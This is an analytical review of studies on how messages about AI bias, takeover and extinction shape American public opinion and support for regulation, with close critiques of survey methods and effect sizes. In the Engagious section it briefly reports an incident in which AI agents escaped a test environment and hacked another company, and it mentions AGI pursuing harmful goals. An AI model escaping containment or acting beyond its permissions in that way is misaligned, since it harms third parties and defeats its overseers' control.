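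| Humans and AI | AI competes with people and may replace them | People design, use and interpret AI |
| Why AI does harm | Glitches, or differences in what rich and poor can afford | AI reproduces existing inequalities |
| What regulation is for | Stopping bad actors | Changing how the industry designs and uses AI |

The third obstacle includes the idea of a takeover. Interviewees assumed that AI never stops improving, so they reasoned that robots would eventually surpass people and, in the most extreme version, take over. Conklin and colleagues attribute this partly to science fiction and partly to ideas about intelligence. When interviewees thought of intelligence as stored information, they saw AI as naturally superior, because the internet holds more than any person can remember. But when they thought of it as creativity and feeling, they doubted that AI could replace people at all.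 One interviewee compared the idea of robots caring for children or sick patients to "a dress made of water".

Twenty-five interviews are enough to discover most common ideas but too few to measure how common each one is. If one in ten Americans holds an idea, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen people will hold it. But if 20 of the 25 hold an assumption, the true share of Americans who do could be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and only one had no education beyond high school, compared with about a third of the people in the institute's later surveys. Asking about policing may also have made people think of surveillance.

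Which ways of thinking count as obstacles depends on what the communicator wants to say. The experts wanted to talk about bias, so Conklin and colleagues treated fear of an AI takeover as a distraction. If they had interviewed AGI safety researchers instead, they might have treated that fear as a useful starting point and the belief that AI is only a tool as the obstacle.

Some of the 2020 findings may also be out of date. Interviewees then mostly assumed that technology companies meant well and could regulate themselves, but Quinnipiac's 2026 poll found little trust in the leaders of AI companies. The focus on bad actors seems to have lasted better, since more people in that poll feared humans using AI than feared AI agents. The 2026 report reduces the five obstacles to four mindsets, including "AI versus humans" and "Bad actors, not rigged systems".

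### How a frame is meant to work

The messages are based on the theory, explained in the FrameWorks Institute's *Fact Sheet* (2024), that people hold several mindsets at once and that the way someone presents a subject brings one of them to the foreground. For example, a man might think of intelligence as stored information when he considers detective work, and as feeling when he considers a sick child. He may welcome AI if he is asked about it after hearing about crime records, but object if he has just heard about a frightened patient. His knowledge of AI is the same in both cases, but a different way of thinking comes to mind more easily.

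This differs from correcting a mistake. The institute advises communicators not to open with a myth to debunk it, because people tend to remember what they hear first. But its messages still contain plenty of information. One is that AI lacks human awareness, which some readers may not have believed before. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. If so, a message can change someone's answer because they learned something from it, without making any mindset more prominent.

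To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give everyone the same facts and vary only the text's emphasis. The institute's surveys mostly compared people who read a message with people who read nothing, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### From short interviews to national surveys

The institute put the total number of participants at 8,255 and dated the testing from December 2022 to August 2024. There were four kinds of test:

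- **Before-and-after interviews:** 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024 answered open questions about AI, read messages and discussed it again.
- **A pilot survey:** 250 people recruited through Prolific rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of five definitions.
- **Group sessions:** 36 people, in six groups of six, discussed messages for two hours in August 2023.
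- **National survey experiments:** 7,867 US adults took part in three surveys, with quotas for characteristics such as age, race, education and party.

In the national surveys, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of several short messages or no message. Readers had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds, then answered questions about bias in AI, misconceptions, policies and whether society could fix the problem. The institute's methods supplement dates these surveys from July 2022 to March 2023, which conflicts with its start date for the testing as a whole, so it is unclear whether the first survey came before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

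The pilot produced a definition of AI as a computer process for finding patterns in huge quantities of data, and most of the later messages were based on it. The FrameWorks Institute concluded that just seeing a definition like this improved people's understanding. But everyone in the pilot read one, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. Only 21% said their understanding had changed.

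### Which messages changed people's answers

Across the three surveys, the institute tested 32 messages, but it published figures for apparently only seven. Each is a percentage difference from the group that read nothing:

| Message | Gist of the wording | Belief measured | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | AI is only as good as its data, and biased data leads to harm | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
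| Garbage in, garbage out (two versions) | As above | Biased AI causes harm (two measures) | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| Human involvement (two versions) | People choose the data, design the system and interpret the results | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| Echo | AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| Echo with power | AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
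| Amplification | AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| Amplification | As above | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

Five of these differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level: two for "garbage in, garbage out" and one each for human involvement, the echo with power and amplification. Another four were significant only at the looser 10% level. None of the differences for the plain echo was significant at either level.

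The institute didn't publish the averages or standard deviations needed to standardise these effects, but a rough estimate is possible for human involvement. If the researchers divided people evenly, each group had about 225 members. With groups that size, a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level is about 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. The smaller of the two human involvement effects is presumably in that range, which would put the larger at about 0.22 to 0.26. Both are small by the usual convention.

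They also come from an easy test, in which people read that humans are involved at every stage of AI and then said whether AI needs humans. Some of the change may only show that they had read the text, as with the ratings of Corion's autonomy in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues. A harder test would be to ask about something the message doesn't mention, such as who should be liable when an AI causes an accident.

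With so many messages, some results will also look significant by chance. Comparing all 32 messages with the control group on just one score from each of the five sets of questions makes 160 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about four of those would still be significant in the direction the institute hoped for, and the institute published five such results. Similar results for two versions of a message are only partly reassuring, because both versions were compared with the same control group. If that group happened to score unusually high on a misconception, both would look effective.

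### The messages that failed or disappeared

On its own, the definition of AI didn't make people more aware of bias. The institute recommends it anyway because it introduces the idea that AI depends on data. The institute acknowledges that adding a statement that AI isn't conscious may also have a drawback, because people could conclude that a machine without feelings must be objective.

The plain echo metaphor also failed, while the version about power seemed to work. Comparing the two is useful because their texts were nearly identical, but the institute reports only how each compared with no message. The two versions differed by 4.7 points, less than the 6.5 points between the power version and the control group, so the difference between them may not be statistically significant.

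The institute dropped other ideas with little explanation. It tried seven metaphors in the first interviews, including a telescope, steroids and a rigged game, and of these it recommends only the amplifier. The first survey tested a comparison with shredding documents and taping them back together, which the institute doesn't recommend either. It published no survey figures for messages about fairness, rights, data mining, the government's responsibility or visions of a better future. Many of these probably had little effect, but without the figures readers can't tell which messages failed and which did only slightly worse than a similar message.

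The 2026 report recommends appealing to justice. It says this helped survey participants see that biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. The same survey also tested messages about fairness and rights, so publishing the results for all three would show whether justice was the better appeal.

### No published effect on policy support

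All three surveys asked about policy. The proposals included letting people sue companies whose AI causes harm, requiring companies to check their products for bias every year, and creating a federal regulator. The first survey also asked about halting the use and development of AI until an independent assessment was complete and all concerns had been addressed, which is similar to the pause that other polls ask about. The institute hasn't published the effect of any message on these answers.

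The FrameWorks Institute nonetheless tells communicators in its August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, that presenting AI as an issue of power "increases support for regulation and oversight". The published evidence comes from the interviews, in which people who read such messages talked more about solutions like transparency and stronger industry regulation. But one of those messages urged readers to hold corporations accountable, so some people may have been repeating what they had just read. The third survey tested two messages about a system rigged by the wealthy or by corporations, but their results are missing.

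The report doesn't mention a clear rise in policy support, which suggests that there wasn't one, since it would have been the best advertisement for the programme. The omission is only weak evidence against a small effect, because if a message raised support by 0.1 standard deviations, a comparison between groups of 225 would detect it less than one time in five.

The institute also published no results by political party. Many of the messages name "Black, Brown, and low-income communities" as the people harmed, and the toolkit addresses "progressive movements". Majorities of both parties support AI safety rules in polls, but this wording might persuade Democrats and put off Republicans. An average across all participants could hide that difference.

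### Reassuring people about a takeover

In the group sessions and interviews, some participants argued at first that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. According to the FrameWorks Institute, they seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and began to discuss AI as something people control. Real-life examples of unfair decisions in policing or health care also moved the group discussions away from existential threats and towards preventing harm.

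The report doesn't give the number of people who changed their minds, and there was no comparison group that discussed AI without reading the statement. Some participants may have deferred to the statement because it looked authoritative. The result is still plausible, because people in the Corion experiments who read that an AI was sentient also assumed it was more autonomous. People who read that AI isn't conscious may therefore assume it has no will of its own.

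If the reassurance works that way, it shouldn't carry over to a description of AGI that sets its own goals. Sentience no longer raised perceived harm when the Corion texts also covered autonomy. People who read that AGI would choose its own goals should therefore be about as worried whether or not they also read that it would feel nothing. Many safety researchers would consider that worry reasonable, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

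The toolkit advises against portraying AI as unstoppable or as having its own intentions. The first piece of advice suits campaigners who want AGI delayed or banned, since they need people to believe that a delay is possible. The second is harder for them to follow, because much of what they fear is an AI acting on aims that nobody chose. The institute did not test warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) discuss those warnings in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

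Reassuring people about AI could raise or lower their support for AGI policy. Perceived risk predicts support for bans, so a message that calms fears of a takeover might lower support slightly. But believing that governments can regulate AI also seems to predict support, so a message that convinces people AI is under human control might raise it by making regulation seem feasible. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

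### Which parts apply to AGI

The message that people decide what to build applies to AGI as well as to a policing algorithm. Other messages fit AGI badly. One is that humans must eventually interpret AI's results and put them to use, which is already untrue of some AI agents. The surveys also counted agreement that "AI can do everything that humans can do" as a misconception, although that is close to a definition of AGI. A participant who had AGI in mind could understand the term and still score worse.

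The last interviews took place in August 2024. Since then, many more Americans have started using chatbots, and warnings about rogue agents have been in the news. A sentence about AI's lack of awareness may be less convincing to someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year. The toolkit's updated definition adds that AI uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", but it still doesn't describe an AI that carries out a task on its own.

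The surveys also measured people's answers only once, right after they read a message. The FrameWorks Institute's own *Moving Mindsets* (2021) distinguishes a "temporary switch", in which a message briefly activates a mindset, from three lasting kinds of change: applying a familiar mindset to something new, making one mindset more dominant through repetition, and replacing one mindset with another. The institute says a temporary switch won't last without sustained reinforcement. Its example of replacement is smoking, which the public came to see as harmful only gradually over the 20th century.

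Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. A message may therefore immediately strengthen someone's support for AI oversight without making them more likely to call a politician about it.

Policy can also change without a shift in mindsets. The institute cites the campaign against artificial trans fats in processed food, which won bans without changing Americans' underlying views of food. Rules on AGI might pass in the same way. Most Americans already say they want safety standards and an off switch for powerful AI, so campaigners may gain more by persuading legislators to act than by changing how the public pictures AGI.

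## Warnings of extinction compared with messages about nearer harms

Three groups have tested warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and their results seem to disagree. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that such warnings made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe without making them dismiss present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction were less likely to make people act than messages on any of five other themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends talking about catastrophe, but only after discussing jobs, children and a real case of AI misbehaviour.

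Much of the disagreement arises because the three groups measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi asked people what harm AI could do, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, and Engagious recorded how much people approved of a script as they listened to it. All three studied AI in general rather than AGI by name.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

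Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 US participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the US.

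The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with a few opening lines each, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

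The table shows how people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
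| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is typical of a five-point scale, they rose by a little over 0.2 standard deviations.

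The only sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated immediate harm 0.42 points less significant on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the June difference was in the opposite direction. The average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

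In February, reading headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, rather than distracting them from such harm. This fits the affect heuristic. If the headlines made people feel worse about AI, they may have judged it more harshly on everything.

Hoes and Gilardi did not ask how worried people were in any of these questions, so "concern" is a loose word for what they measured. The capability question is also ambiguous. They asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, but someone might be sure that AI could kill everyone and also sure that it won't. They noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the article gives no estimate of how the warnings affected the perceived likelihood of existential harm, which probably matters more for policy.

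Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for a petition in the first experiment and for AI policies in the second. The article doesn't report those results, although the data are public.

Their finding is about individuals, but the distraction that critics worry about may happen in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding doesn't settle how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a senator can worry about both bias and extinction but may have time for only one hearing. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that debating distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

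### What "strongest" meant in the test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 US adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

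Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), prevents people from rating everything highly, so acquiescence can't affect the result. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, which is plenty for a reliable ranking.

Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children ranked second. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

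But MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. Suppose that 2 in 100 people would sign a petition without reading any message, 10 would sign after a message about extinction, and 12 would sign after one about jobs. Extinction could come last in a MaxDiff test even though it made people five times as likely to sign. The jobs messages could also have come first without persuading anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that read no messages and didn't observe whether anyone signed anything.

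The method also counts how many people prefer a message, which may not be what a campaign needs. A message about jobs will win if most people find it slightly more compelling, even if the extinction message would persuade one person in fifty to volunteer every weekend. The researchers say that warnings of mortal danger moved them and other members of the AI safety community to act.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher.

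The result for jobs is less clear than the ranking suggests. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children had the most consistent scores, and Trippenbach and colleagues consider the subject bipartisan.

All four authors work for organisations that want to influence opinion or policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one is at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to find that warnings about it fail. However, they also base their case for talking about nearer harms on psychology and earlier polling, and they present the message test as confirming that case.

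### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages might fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI.

Their own results count somewhat against the first reason, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The third reason fits the results best, because most people have had a job and many have children, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. It would also explain how the nuclear war film *The Day After* could influence opinion in 1983. The researchers point out that viewers at the time knew what had happened to Hiroshima,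 and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities.

They also use Google searches as evidence. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot set off a surge in searches for "AI suicide". The 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, had produced no comparable rise. This suggests that a concrete tragedy can make people interested in rules. But Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest peak on the chart, so "close to zero" can still mean many searches, and someone who searches for a news story may not want a law.

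Messages about children may mobilise people, but the message test didn't measure which rules those people wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that campaigns might instead lead to age limits on chatbots. Age limits would do nothing about an AGI that pursues harmful goals.

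### The Seismic Foundation's audience groups

The Seismic Foundation also looked for people who would be easiest to mobilise. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and a program sorted them into 20 groups. The foundation singled out five of these for being both worried about some aspect of AI and inclined to take civic action, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two:

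| Group | Size in the five countries | Typical members | Main worries about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tech-Positive Urbanites | 20.2 million | Educated, keen users of AI, often in mid-level office jobs, frequent protesters | Their own jobs and finances |
| World Guardians | 31.2 million | Fairly affluent, slightly older, socially progressive, frequent voters | Future generations, relationships, AI in warfare and politics |

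The views of the Tech-Positive Urbanites are another reason to doubt that familiarity with AI makes people relaxed about it. They are more willing than most people to let AI manage their money, yet twice as likely to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. Among the World Guardians, 60% think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe both groups as particularly receptive to messages about nearer harms, but they infer this from what the groups worry about. The message test covered only the US, and its published results are broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, not by audience group. The World Guardians also worry about existential risks, which they see as one more threat alongside climate change, so they might respond better to extinction messages than the average American did.

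### From jobs to catastrophe in one script

Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and August 2026. Participants heard a script about AI and turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about it at each moment, then discussed it. The firm did two rounds and rewrote the script in between.

It recommends a four-stage script. The speaker begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. The speaker next describes a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The third stage covers future catastrophe, from people misusing AI to AI acting on its own, and the speaker finishes with specific rules.

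In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the incident, which it says had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

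A real event may plausibly persuade people more than a billionaire's prediction, but these tests are weak evidence for that because several parts of the script changed at once. The second version also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the word "dehumanizing," and it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious published neither its dial scores nor the number of participants. It also doesn't report trying the stages in another order, so we don't know whether catastrophe has to come third.

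Listeners may turn a dial up because a sentence is well put or because they already agreed with it, so dial ratings don't measure whether a message changed their minds. Listeners who turn the dial down at the mention of extinction may think the claim is false or may simply find it unpleasant.

In the first round, participants supported six specific rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules in the recommended script include government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents, an off switch and tighter export controls on AI chips. If people want these rules anyway, a campaigner who fails to convince them about extinction may lose little support. Conservatives were warmer towards specific rules than towards "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

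Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm calls the arguments weak, and a more convincing script might have reduced support for the rules more.

### Where the three tests still conflict

| | Hoes and Gilardi | Trippenbach and colleagues | Engagious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people did | Rated the harm AI could do | Chose the message most likely to make them act | Turned a dial while listening |
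| Comparison | People who read no headlines | Other messages | An earlier script |
| Result for catastrophe | More people believed AI could cause it | Least likely theme to prompt action | Believable after a real incident |

These results are compatible. After reading about extinction, a man may accept that AI could cause it but still choose the message about his daughter as the one that would make him write to his senator. He may also turn his dial up for both messages when he hears them in a sensible order.

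Studies conflict on whether most people can take in warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with them. That is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi, who changed people's answers with five headlines. Many people may still have ignored the headlines, since an average can rise when only some respond. But a ranking of messages is far from enough evidence that people are incapable of engaging with such warnings.

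The practical advice also conflicts. Trippenbach and colleagues would build a movement around nearer harms and hope that the resulting rules also cover catastrophe, while Engagious would talk about both in the same speech. The tests took place nine or ten months apart, with the incident in between, so extinction might rank higher today. A researcher could test whose advice is better by randomly assigning people to hear about nearer harms, catastrophe or both, and then asking everyone about the same rules.

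### Messages that changed support for rules

Experiments that measured policy support provide more direct evidence. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned US adults to read a hopeful mock news article about AI, a warning article of similar length or only a short definition of AI. Both articles were mainly about everyday subjects rather than AGI or extinction. For example, the hopeful one promised personalised teaching, while the warning said that students might never learn to write.

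The table compares each article with the definition alone, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Hopeful article | Warning article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

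The warning reduced support for developing AI (by nearly 0.4 standard deviations) much more than it raised support for regulation (by about 0.12). These figures use a standard deviation of about 1.8 for both questions, estimated from the published significance levels. Someone can turn against a technology without concluding that the federal government should regulate it. Many people also already consider regulation important, which leaves less room for support to rise.

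These figures are less certain because the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to read. The control group had 1,330 people, and the article groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal, more than a third of the people given an article dropped out, and those who stayed were probably more patient or more interested in AI. This difference can't easily explain why the two articles moved support for AI in opposite directions, but it could account for some of the small effect on regulation.

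Another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, did test warnings of existential and catastrophic risk, and varied their emotional tone. A fearful message raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message raised support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think that regulation would work. Beliefs about effectiveness also predicted support in the AIMS data and in research on climate policy. The experiment's results suggest that the best message for winning support depends on the policy and isn't always the most frightening one.

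Warnings about jobs have had less effect on policy support than their first place in the MaxDiff test might suggest. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no date. The experiment is one of the few to describe something close to AGI under OpenAI's economic definition.

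The forecasts made people slightly more worried about unemployment but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job losses, perhaps because people found it more believable than an imminent date. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect effects of about 0.16 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.12, which was the effect on regulation in the experiment with news articles, so the two results are compatible. The policies were also meant mostly to help workers, whereas someone who fears AGI might prefer to slow its development.

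### Longer explanations, and whether effects last

A headline or short article leaves out most of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at an hour-long Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put counter-arguments to him, and the audience asked questions afterward.

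Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher figure afterwards, and two gave a lower one.

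The event had no control group, and people who attend a talk with that title are unusual. Some may also have given a higher number because they had just heard an author argue for one. The survey had no question about a specific rule, but the share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. A study of 500 Americans and Dutch people found a similar average rise of 7 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, after they read or watched news items about the danger. It also had no control group.

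Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, surveyed 100 people in a pilot. After about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But participants reported their own change, and it is easy to say that something one has just read made a difference. The 80% is therefore not comparable with the small effects in randomised experiments.

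Field tested explanations of AGI risk in a randomised experiment, but the participants were AI experts. Each read one of four texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The texts didn't significantly change their beliefs. But with 111 experts split among four texts, only a very large effect would have been detectable, and experts have usually heard the arguments before.

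No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned members of the public to an explanation of AGI or superintelligence and measured their support for specific rules, then measured it again weeks later. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, comes fairly close. It randomly assigns people to different videos and measures support for AI regulation, but its main outcomes concern work, income and redistribution. Its results don't seem to be published yet.

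Research on other political subjects suggests that much of any effect would fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the effect of talking to a human persuader fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

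If 40% of the effect of a warning article also lasted for a month, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations in support for regulation would shrink to about 0.05. A researcher would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A conversation lasting several minutes may leave a stronger memory than an article. But people keep hearing about AI in the news, and a new incident could remind them of the warning.

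### A new picture, or only more worry?

None of these experiments recorded what people pictured before and after a message, so they can't show that any message replaced one mental model with another. The closest evidence comes from the capability question in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because what people think AI can do is part of their mental model, whether or not it frightens them. The existential headlines changed answers to that question in two separate samples.

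But participants also rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, as about the same as that of immediate harm. That would be a strange answer from someone vividly picturing the end of humanity. Both ratings may have been close to the top of the scale, or people may have agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe without imagining one in any detail.

Images alone don't seem to change support for AI much. In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, text about AI's promise or danger changed support, but images of film villains had no effect on their own.

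The Engagious focus groups suggest another possibility, that a message can make people take an old picture more seriously. When participants heard about the incident, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, probably partly because the script had mentioned Hollywood. But according to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the danger as scaremongering. They seem to have had the same films in mind as people who find AI takeover far-fetched, but to have changed their minds about whether something like it could happen.
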